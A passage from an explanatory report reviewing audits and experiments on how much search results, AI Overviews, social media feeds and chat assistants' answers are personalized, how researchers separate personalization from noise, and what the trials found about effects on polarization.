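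Search results seem to differ much more between countries than between American states, judging by an accident in the study. Google sent British links to nine of the 22 machines the researchers had rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, apparently because it had the wrong location for their IP addresses.

### Location and political searches

Location could still produce a filter bubble if Google used it to tailor political results, since people's politics, income and race vary with where they live. *Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) tested this by giving the mobile version of Google the coordinates of 59 places. Fifteen were voting districts about a mile apart in one Ohio county, 22 were other counties in Ohio, and 22 were in different states. The researchers sent every query twice at the same moment from each place so they could subtract the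 noise.

For local terms such as "bank", "hospital" and "KFC", location changed 18 to 34 percent of the results, and the differences grew with distance. Results for politicians' names and for controversial topics such as abortion varied so little by location that the researchers could hardly tell the differences from noise, meaning the variation between identical searches. The amount of noise depended on the query. Results for "Starbucks" were fairly stable, but two identical searches for "school" could return quite different pages, so anyone who compared two towns with a single search for "school" in each would have overestimated the effect of location.

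In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) report a field study of political searches in the weeks after Donald Trump's first inauguration. They asked 187 people to install a browser extension that ran the same searches in a normal window and in a private one, which withholds the user's cookies and login. Both sets of searches came from the same place, so location could not explain the differences between them.

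Robertson and colleagues compared the pages by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the results people see first. If S and T are the two lists, RBO takes the share of results they have in common down to each depth d and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at every step:

RBO(S, T) = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · |S₁..d ∩ T₁..d| / d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on

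In the pharmacist's example, the lists share the first result, 1 of the first 2, all of the first 3 and 3 of the first 4. With p set to 0.9, the weighted average overlap across these four depths is about 0.82. This is higher than the Jaccard index of 0.6 because the lists agree at the top.

The researchers concluded that personalization of these political searches was relatively low. It was 19.3 percent higher for people signed in to Google than for others, and higher for people who used more of Google's products. It didn't differ between Democrats and Republicans. People with only mild opinions of Trump, for or against, saw the largest differences. The researchers found this intriguing because experiments with biased rankings suggest that such people are the easiest to sway. Hannák's audit had separated personalization from noise, but this one couldn't because it used only one window of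 each kind. The noise should have been similar for everyone, though, so the comparison between signed-in and signed-out users is still valid.

Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*, put an upper limit on personalization using a much larger group. They analysed search results donated by more than 4,000 people during Germany's 2017 federal election campaign. The donors' computers automatically searched for 16 parties and politicians every four hours, according to an earlier report by Krafft and colleagues (2018) that covered more than 1,500 of the donors. In searches for a politician's name, fewer than two results out of ten, on average, could have been personalized. Noise and location could also have caused some of the differences between people's results, so the true number was probably lower.

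*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021) describes an audit with the most realistic simulated users. There were 150 of them in 25 American cities, with two Democrats, two Republicans and two non-partisans in each. Every day for more than three months, the partisan users visited partisan websites and ran partisan searches without signing in to any account. All 150 also searched Google daily for the same election terms, such as "illegal ballots".

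The mean Jaccard index between two users' pages was 0.58, or roughly six shared results out of eight, which is a bigger difference than most earlier audits found. The figure comes from searches made on the same day, not at the same moment, and it does not subtract the differences between identical users. The researchers got similar results when they narrowed the time window, but noise and location could still account for much of the difference.

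Their evidence on what Google favoured is stronger. The more often a simulated user had visited its regular websites, the more of those sites appeared in its results. Google also favoured local news, so users in Democratic cities saw somewhat more liberal results than users in Republican cities. The users' own politics made no difference, even after months of partisan browsing. The sites that rose because of earlier visits were mostly popular and fairly centrist, while the more partisan ones were too obscure to reach the first page.

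The newer audit contradicts the one from 2012 and 2013 on whether past visits affect results. Google may have changed since then, or the earlier accounts may not have had long enough histories. Even so, the newer audit gives little reason to fear that Google shows partisans only what they already believe, because a Republican in a Democratic city got results with the same local tilt as the Democrats there.

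### What happens without a control for noise

In June 2018 DuckDuckGo, which advertises its search engine as more private than Google, asked American volunteers to search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. on a Sunday, first signed out in a private window and then in a normal one. DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* reports that most participants got results that nobody else got. In private windows, this was true of 52 of the 76 desktop users for "gun control" and 70 for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo concluded that nobody could use Google without being in its filter bubble, and that private browsing gave almost no protection.

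But no participant ran the same search twice in the same kind of window, so the company could not tell how much the results would have varied anyway. It wrongly assumed that nearly everyone would see the same page without a filter bubble. Hannák and colleagues had already shown that data centres and experimental rankings can produce different results for identical accounts.

Counting unique pages also made the variation look larger. If two links changed places, DuckDuckGo counted a new version of the page, even if everything else was the same. For "gun control", only 19 different websites appeared in the ordinary links across all 76 pages, after DuckDuckGo replaced local sites with a placeholder. With about ten links on each page, most people must have seen many of the same sites.

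Results varied about as much in private windows as in normal ones. DuckDuckGo took this as evidence that Google recognizes people even when they are signed out, for instance by their IP address and the technical details of their device. But the variation would also be similar if personal data had little effect in either kind of window.

DuckDuckGo's best evidence was that one person's normal and private results pages were more alike than different people's pages were. For "gun control", the average edit distance was 1.03 between a person's two pages and 2.89 between the private pages of two random people. So something that stayed the same for each person affected the results. It could have been a hidden profile, but also their town or the data centre that handled their search. DuckDuckGo had replaced links to local outlets by hand, but this would not remove the effect of location on the order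 of links to national outlets.

Google replied that the study wrongly treated any difference as personalization, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo’s Claims of Creating a “Filter Bubble”*. In Axios' *Google search results vary widely by user, new study says* (2018), the company added that it rarely personalized results, and did so mostly to clarify vague searches. Google had as much of a stake in the dispute as DuckDuckGo. It also defined personalization more narrowly and, according to Search Engine Land, doesn't count adapting results to a location. This removes much of the conflict between Google's statement and the 11.7 percent that Hannák and colleagues found, since most of that seemed to come from location.

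### What people are shown and what they choose

Even if Google shows Democrats and Republicans similar pages, they may click on different links. For a 2023 study in *Nature*, Ronald Robertson and his colleagues recruited 1,021 people around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, according to Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* The participants installed a browser extension that recorded which links Google showed them and which news they engaged with.

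Google showed Democrats and Republicans results that differed little in political leaning, Rutgers reports. The results were similar even though people in the study chose their own search terms, which could have differed by party. People's own politics and choices did more than Google's ranking to determine how much partisan and unreliable news they engaged with. This fits Bruns's view that people filter the news themselves. It also means a search engine can show people opposing views without getting them to read any.

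A list of links lets users choose which results to read. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed searches from March 2025, people were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session when an AI Overview (Google's AI-written summary) appeared. If fewer people choose for themselves, differences between the summaries will matter more than the same differences between lists of links did.

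### Audits since 2024

Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, found more tailoring than most of the older audits. In the spring of 2024 they had simulated users in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for information about the war in Gaza and everyday matters such as how to tie a tie. The users in one group differed only in location. A second group also set their browsers to the main language of their country. A third group did the same and had also visited 20 news pages, either about the conflict or on subjects such as health and sport. None had a Google account.

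Results differed between countries on all three engines, and more so for queries about the conflict. The differences were largest on DuckDuckGo. The slant of the top news articles also differed. ChatGPT classified fewer of the articles in Google's first three results as pro-Palestinian for users in Israel and New York. Human raters judged many articles differently from ChatGPT, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

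Adding a browsing history made the results differ more on every engine, but the increase was statistically significant only on Google. This is evidence against Google's statement that it does not use the browsing history of people who are signed out. The audit does not isolate the effect of browsing history well, because it used only ten queries at this stage and its main comparison combined history with differences in country and language. Together with the 2020 audit, it makes it hard to maintain that Google ignores the history of signed-out users, but neither audit shows that history changes results more than location does.

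AI Overviews now reach more than two billion people, according to a Google figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sources of these summaries vary more than ordinary search results. They sent 100 queries from Austin and Newark and from two kinds of device, and also ran each search twice at the same time. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the two sets of sources.

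| What differed between the two searches | Ordinary results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| City | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Device (phone or desktop) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Random variation between identical searches was much larger than the effect of the city. Repeating a search lowered the index from 1, a perfect match, to 0.78 for ordinary results, and changing the city lowered it only another 0.02. Overviews varied more than ordinary results between identical searches, but changing the city affected both about equally. In a 2012 test by Hannák and colleagues that sent all searches to one data centre, identical searches scored 0.998. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Grossman and colleagues collected their results through a commercial service. Even so, an audit today needs many repeated searches.

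Grossman and colleagues also ran the 100 queries from one researcher's signed-in browser. The results differed from the commercial service's results about as much as two runs of the service differed from each other. This suggests that the researcher's account had little or no effect on the sources in either ordinary results or overviews. However, one account can't represent everyone, and this one belonged to someone who was studying search engines.

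The sources Google showed differed far more between its products than between users. For the same query, the sources of an AI Overview and the ordinary results below it had an average Jaccard index of only 0.18, where 1 means the two sets are identical. A person who reads the overview may therefore rely on mostly different websites from one who scrolls past it, even without personalization.

Other audits also found that location has little effect on overviews within one country. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) covers 528 searches about pregnancy and baby care from five American cities, and overviews appeared about equally often in each city. The wording of the overviews often changed even when the searches were identical. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that overviews appeared less often in Germany than in the United States,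 but found no other systematic difference.

Language had a much larger effect. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found little overlap between the websites Google's overviews drew on for Chinese queries and those they drew on for English queries, with a Jaccard index of 0.034.

In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) applied the paired-control method to web search in ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked each of 300 questions twice from every location and measured how much less the sources overlapped between locations than between identical requests. A score of 0 means location had no effect beyond noise.

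For questions such as "best plumber near me", ChatGPT's answers had a difference score of 0.14 between two American cities. The score was 0.00 for questions unrelated to place, such as which robot vacuum to buy. Gemini's answers showed no difference between New York and Los Angeles, but between countries they scored 0.43 for nearby services and 0.23 even for questions unrelated to place.

ChatGPT took the location from the city that the researchers' software declared and ignored the network connection, while Gemini used the network connection and ignored the declared city. An auditor who changed only one of these signals could wrongly conclude that one of the systems ignores location. Chen and Koudas tested small models through the companies' developer interfaces, so people using the consumer apps may get different results. They also gave the systems no memories or user profiles, so their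 figures measure the effect of location alone.

None of these audits tested AI Mode, where personalization in Google Search could now go furthest. To measure the effect of letting AI Mode use Gmail, auditors would need real people's accounts, or simulated ones with years of plausible email, because an empty inbox gives it nothing to personalize with.

### What the audits cannot see

An audit can detect personalization but can't rule it out. Hannák and colleagues acknowledged that Google might personalize results based on features they hadn't tested, or for queries they hadn't tried. Their simulated users had 30 days of history, while the pharmacist may have used the same Google account for 15 years. Field studies avoid the problem of short histories because people search from their own accounts, but researchers can't tell which part of a person's history caused a difference in results.

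Most audits use the same queries for everyone, but outside an audit people choose their own. A pharmacist who searches for "signs of a toxic manager" will get different pages from one who searches for "how to get on with my manager", and an audit with fixed queries can't show how much of the difference between people's results comes from their wording.

The measures compare addresses or websites, not the content of the pages. The Jaccard index falls by the same amount whether Google replaces a careers guide with an equivalent one or with a link to a recruitment firm. It can also miss changes in AI Overviews, because two summaries of the same sources may differ in emphasis.

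An average of one changed result in ten could mean that everyone sees one different link, or that a tenth of users see an entirely different page. Krafft's donors and Robertson's participants were volunteers, and may have included few people with unusual search histories. A person who searches mostly about self-harm or gambling could get very different results without changing the average much.

The audits also did not track whether people made worse decisions because of the results they saw. The *Nature* study went furthest, but it only recorded what people engaged with. Researchers can therefore estimate how much personalization changes a page of search results, but they have no comparable estimate of how many people it harms.

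## How much recommendation feeds are personalized, and what that does to people

A search engine can use the query to return useful results without any information about the person searching. A recommendation feed, such as YouTube's home page or the stream of posts on TikTok or X, has no query, so it has to predict what will hold someone's attention, mainly from what they watched, liked or skipped before.

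X released the code behind its feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. X describes a system that collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, then ranks them all with a model based on Grok, the language model behind the platform's chatbot. From the user's history of likes, replies and shares, the model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of these ways. A post's score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

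score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like and 5 for a reply, and the model predicts a 10 percent chance that the pharmacist will like a post about bad hospital managers and a 4 percent chance that she will reply. That post scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.04, or 0.30. A gardening post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.25, so it ranks lower. For a colleague who never responds to complaints about work, the post about managers might score 0.05 and rank too low to be seen. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two people can get very different feeds without typing anything.

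### How closely a feed follows its user

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) uses real users' viewing histories to estimate that TikTok picks 30 to 50 percent of a user's first thousand videos to suit their apparent interests. Slightly more than half of the videos seemed to be picked this way, but the estimate is lower because about 20 percent also seemed to be in a randomized version of the data. The search audits measured personalization differently, but the one or two changed links they found on a page of ten are a much smaller share.

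Feeds also become more personalized with use. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok's recommendations moved further from the common pool of videos over time, rather than converging on whatever was popular. The recommendations did not respond immediately to what a user had just done, although many users believe they do.

Audits with simulated users find smaller differences. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), watching videos made an account's feed only about 2 percent less similar to a control account's. Watching had more effect than following a creator, and watching for longer had more effect still. When simulated users showed their interests through explicit actions, TikTok first offered a wide range of topics and concentrated on those interests only after about a thousand videos. An audit that stops sooner will underestimate how personalized the feed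 can become. The researchers also had trouble reproducing older audits of TikTok, so any figure for a particular feed may go out of date quickly.

### What YouTube recommends and what people choose

Most of the research on feeds and politics concerns YouTube, which has said that recommendations account for 70 percent of viewing time. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube possibly one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century. She argued that each recommendation tends to be a little more extreme than the last video, leading viewers down a "rabbit hole". This is a stronger claim than the one Pariser made about filter bubbles.

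Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, tested both claims with 100,000 simulated users. They estimated each video's political slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed R prominent right-wing accounts and L prominent left-wing ones, then

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

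A video whose sharers followed 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing accounts would score 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each simulated user watched 100 videos in one of five bands, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the user's home page and had the user follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

The home pages matched the users' politics. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 percent of the very-right users and a very-left one for 58 percent of the very-left users. But even for the very-left users, there was a 16 percent chance that their first recommendation would be from the right. As for rabbit holes, the very-right users got more very-right videos as they went on, but the videos hardly became more extreme, with their average slant rising from 0.77 to 0.79.

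Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that other researchers had listed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic. The lists were broad, including socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white-nationalist ones. These channels were rare as a share of recommendations, never supplying more than 2.5 percent, but 36 percent of the simulated users encountered at least one of them along the trail.

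Simulated users who always accept the next recommendation can't show what a person would have watched without it. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used real viewing histories in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). For each of 125 people, most of them chosen because they watched far-right videos, four simulated users watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, in order. One then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar. The difference in partisanship between the person's own path and a rule-based path estimates how much of the viewing came from the person's preferences.

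The simulated users who relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The gap was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, simulated users with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They persisted longer on the home page, especially for users with a longer far-right history.

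These findings are compatible with Haroon's. YouTube can recommend more far-right videos to a far-right viewer than to anyone else and still recommend a milder mix than that viewer would choose. One weakness of the comparison is that it would count the effects of past recommendations as preference. A real person's history already contains videos they reached through recommendations, and years of recommendations may have helped form their tastes.

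Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied how people get to extreme channels. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. A small group who had scored high on hostility towards women or Black people in surveys accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels, which promote discredited views in milder form. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived by links from other sites. Among people who subscribed to none of these channels, only 3 percent watched a video from one after a recommendation.

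YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend less of this material, so Chen and colleagues could not say what happened before the change. Some of the resentful viewers may have formed their habits then. They treat the 3 percent as a lower bound, which would still be millions of people on a platform with more than 250 million American users.

Researchers disagree about which political side YouTube favours overall. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 simulated users, found a tilt to the left. On TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a Republican skew that the videos' popularity did not explain. A tilt that reaches every user may matter a great deal in an election, but it isn't personalization, and an experiment that switches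 a whole algorithm on or off will measure the two effects together.

### Experiments that changed the feed

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

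People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less incivility and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, their political knowledge, opinions and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party, as opposed to disagreement over policy) did not differ significantly from those of people with the ranked feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related trials on Meta's platforms, which reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements. None found an effect on polarization.

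An experiment on X suggests why removing a ranked feed might do so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and those who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

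Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change. Among the much larger group who had started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed no political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and those activists' posts would keep appearing after a switch to a chronological feed. Meta's users had years to follow accounts the algorithm showed them, so removing it for three months may have come too late to undo its effect. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who accept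 the default.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube so that they could control every recommendation. They ran four experiments with just under 9,000 participants in total. In three of them, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. In one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the other, the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides.

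Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Most of the effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were small shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than videos of constant extremity. The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is short for a test of radicalization but far longer than the exposure in most experiments on persuasion.

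Two other trials changed how much hostile political content people saw and did find effects on polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a trial of 1,256 X users recruited before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post in their feeds for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic rules, such as support for political violence. For a week, a browser extension either moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed or added more such posts.

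Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are very uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States.

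Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger trial across Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. They compared the usual feeds with five alternatives, most of which gave more prominence to posts that might appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the usual feeds there.

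Immediate reactions are easier to detect than lasting ones. In Piccardi's trial, participants who saw more hostile posts reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale in surveys placed inside the feed, but there was no significant difference in their emotions after the experiment. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about each political side. Posts the algorithm selected left them with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. The long trials found little evidence that such reactions add up over months.

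### From feeds to assistants

None of these experiments compared a personalized feed with an otherwise identical feed that used no personal data. Even a chronological feed reflects the user's choices, because it shows posts from accounts the user follows.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Personal data that remained in both |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking by the platform, or newest first | Friends and accounts the user had chosen |
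| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking by X, or newest first | Accounts the user had chosen |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of recommendations that agreed with the last video | The user's own choice of each video |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile political posts | X's personalized selection |
| Stray and colleagues | Prominence of constructive posts or added news | The platforms' personalized selection |

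Gauthier's trial found the clearest change in opinions, but X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for everyone else. Some of the effect may therefore come from a tilt that all users shared rather than from personalization. In Stray's trial, one of the two alternatives that reduced polarization on their own worked by adding news matched to each user's interests, so personalization was part of what reduced polarization.

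The trials still weaken the common inference that if a chat assistant gives two people very different answers, those answers will change them. Feeds are among the most personalized products in wide use, but when researchers altered them substantially, people's average beliefs moved by a few points or not at all. Behaviour changed more readily, with people spending less time on the platform, picking different videos or following new accounts. If assistants work the same way, memory might affect how often the pharmacist consults one, and about what, before it has much effect on what the pharmacist believes.

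Personalization may influence people more in an assistant than in a feed. A feed can only select from posts that others wrote for an audience, while an assistant writes for one reader, who has usually asked for help. The trials also measured opinions on parties and prominent policies, which many people have held for years. Liu and colleagues warn that recommendations might have more influence on less familiar issues. The pharmacist who asks whether to change jobs is undecided and may well act on the answer within a week.

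### Small groups and slow change

Critics of feeds reply that short trials and averages would miss the harm they fear most. The arithmetic supports them on averages. Suppose a feed made 2 percent of its users 50 degrees colder towards the other party and had no effect on the rest. The average would fall by only 1 degree. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 degrees and a trial compares two groups of 1,000, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the difference between them) is

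25 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 1.1 degrees

The trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 3 degrees, so it would usually find no effect. Asking people the same question before the trial reduces the error, but the average can still hide a severe effect on a few people.

Researchers can look for vulnerable groups, but they have to know which traits to check. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that age, education, interest in politics or heavy use of YouTube made a difference. In Gauthier's trial, the change in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to be sure. Chen's resentful viewers are the best-documented group at risk on YouTube. They had mostly found the channels themselves, and their subscriptions then brought them similar recommendations, so personalization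 may have given them more of this content even if it did not first lead them to it.

The evidence on slow change is more mixed. Stray's six-month trial produced no larger an effect than Piccardi's one-week trial, which counts against the idea that small influences steadily accumulate. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, describing Gauthier's results, suggests that party loyalty may take longer to change than any of these trials allowed. Milli and colleagues also point out that ranking for engagement gives people a reason to write divisive posts. A trial that changes only what a few thousand users see leaves that incentive in place.

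Gauthier's asymmetry could also appear in studies of assistants. If memory has already influenced what someone believes or which problems they bring to the assistant, turning it off for a month may change very little, and researchers could mistake a lasting effect for no effect. A trial that randomly gave memory to some new users and not others would avoid this if it ran long enough, but it would need a great many people. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough participants for half-hour sessions, and concluded that if recommendations polarize people by less than their experiments could detect, controlled trials may never show it.

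## How much chat assistants' answers differ from one person to another

Researchers know much less about how assistants' answers differ between users than about how search results or feeds do. An auditor can simulate a user with a month of searches or a hundred watched videos, but a believable two-year history of conversations is much harder to fake. The best evidence from real accounts is from April and May 2025, when 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States asked their own assistants the same 13 questions and sent the answers to researchers.

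### The same questions in 800 accounts

Two papers draw on this field study. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares the answers with those the same models give without any information about the user. *Personalization Double Binds* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues) looks at differences by race and gender.

Participants turned personalization on, pasted each question into a new chat and copied the answer back. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, companies, haircuts and credit cards. The other four came from standard tests of language models, two on medicine and two on everyday ethics. For comparison, the researchers ran tests they call "offline", sending the questions repeatedly to the same models through the companies' developer interfaces (APIs), where nothing carries over from one request to the next.

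To measure how much the recommendations varied, they found the five commonest suggestions for each question and the share of users who received each one. If those shares are s₁ to s₅, then

variation = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

Suppose ten people each ask for five careers they might like, and the five most common suggestions go to nine, eight, seven, six and five of them. The average share is 0.7, so the variation is 0.3, meaning 30 percent of the suggestions fall outside the top five. If everyone got the same five careers, the variation would be 0.

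On this and two related measures, answers varied more in real accounts than offline for all nine questions. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla in 93 percent of offline answers but 35 percent of those in real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. The chance that two randomly chosen answers would both include Tesla was therefore about 86 percent offline (0.93 squared) and 12 percent in real accounts.

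Other answers hardly varied. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 users who got a usable answer about what to cook for dinner. It suggested Ethiopian food to only four, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one.

Factual answers varied too. For one of the medical questions, different users received each of the four possible answers, only one of which was correct. The researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this is weak evidence of how often personal data leads to mistakes. They also gave GPT-4o mini, the ChatGPT model in the study, 514 test questions preceded by an unrelated conversation from one of ten simulated users. For 23 percent of the questions, at least one of these users got an answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs. Another ten offline runs would also have produced some new answers, but an old conversation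 may occasionally change whether a person gets the right answer.

### Why some of the variation is not personalization

The variation score can be high even if an assistant knows nothing about its users. If it picked five careers at random from 20 equally suitable ones, each career would reach about a quarter of users, and the score would be around 0.75. The offline runs show how much the models' answers vary without personal data, but they are an imperfect control because the consumer app also differs from the API in other ways. For example, the app adds its own instructions to the context and may use different settings.

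The Tesla figures suggest that such differences matter. At the time of the study, free ChatGPT users did not yet have memory of past chats, and 162 of the 400 ChatGPT participants had no saved memories. If those 162 had received the same answers as the offline model, at least about 38 percent of all the ChatGPT users would have been told about Tesla. If the reported 35 percent, which is below that minimum, holds for ChatGPT, something other than saved memories must have made the answers more varied. Some of these 162 users may have written custom instructions or paid for a version that remembered past chats, but the app itself is a likely cause.

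More recent evidence shows how far an app can differ from its API. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 117 shopping questions that real people had asked chatbots and put each one to ChatGPT and Gemini three times from signed-out browsers in the Netherlands. They sent the same question to the matching API within a fraction of a second. On average, the app's and the API's answers shared only 12 percent of their source websites for ChatGPT and 15 percent for Gemini. Some of this gap is noise, but none of it can come from memory because the browsers were signed out.

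Chat assistants' answers vary a lot even when the same question is repeated. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT for nearby services twice from the same declared city, the two answers had only 23 percent of the recommended businesses in common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that repeating a question changed whether the answer called any product "best" for 27 to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the system. The pharmacist and a colleague could easily get different advice even if the assistant had no stored memory of either of them.

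In a widely reported industry study, 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* put the chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google's AI at less than 1 in 100. Exact matches are rare even when lists are similar, so this figure can make answers seem more personalized than they are. An assistant that picked five brands at random from only ten could produce 252 different lists, so two answers would match about once in 252 attempts, although they would typically share two or three brands.

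The field study would have been much stronger if each participant had asked every question twice with personalization on and twice with it off. Another weakness was that about half of the people who started the survey dropped out. The researchers also checked a sample of shared ChatGPT conversations, and four of the 32 usable ones contained earlier messages, although participants had been told to start a new conversation.

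Some answers do show personalization. After the researchers removed answers that listed only chain restaurants, users reported that 59 percent of ChatGPT's remaining answers and 81 percent of Gemini's named local places. ChatGPT recommended a dating app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer users, while the API never recommended one. But ChatGPT suggested Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, and only two of them identified as queer men. ChatGPT may have misclassified the others, or its app may draw on a longer list of dating apps than the API does.

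### Race and gender in real and simulated accounts

Comparing groups of users avoids much of the problem of noise, because noise should affect each group about equally. Half of the participants were Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. For each question, Wang and colleagues counted how often each suggestion went to men and to women, then calculated the distance between the two sets of proportions. To test whether chance could explain that distance, they shuffled the labels "man" and "woman" among the users 10,000 times and recalculated it each time. If the real distance was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it was unlikely to be due to chance. They did the same for race.

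The researchers had registered 22 such comparisons in advance, and most showed no statistically significant difference. Both assistants gave men and women different haircut suggestions. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and California neighbourhoods to men and women. Film recommendations hardly varied by race or gender. With about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences, but it found no sign of widespread stereotyping.

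Results for simulated users were very different from those for real users. Wang and colleagues repeated two methods from earlier research, one that began with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" or "Emily Miller" and one that added a phrase such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". With the added phrase, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6 percent of simulated White users. It recommended *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no simulated men. ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 real users, 200 of whom were Black.

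The likely reason is that telling a model to keep someone's race in mind implies that race is relevant to the question. A real account may contain hundreds of facts, few of which mention race, and the software may not add any of them to a question about films. These simulations can show how a model would use a fact about someone, but they provide little evidence of how often that fact reaches the model.

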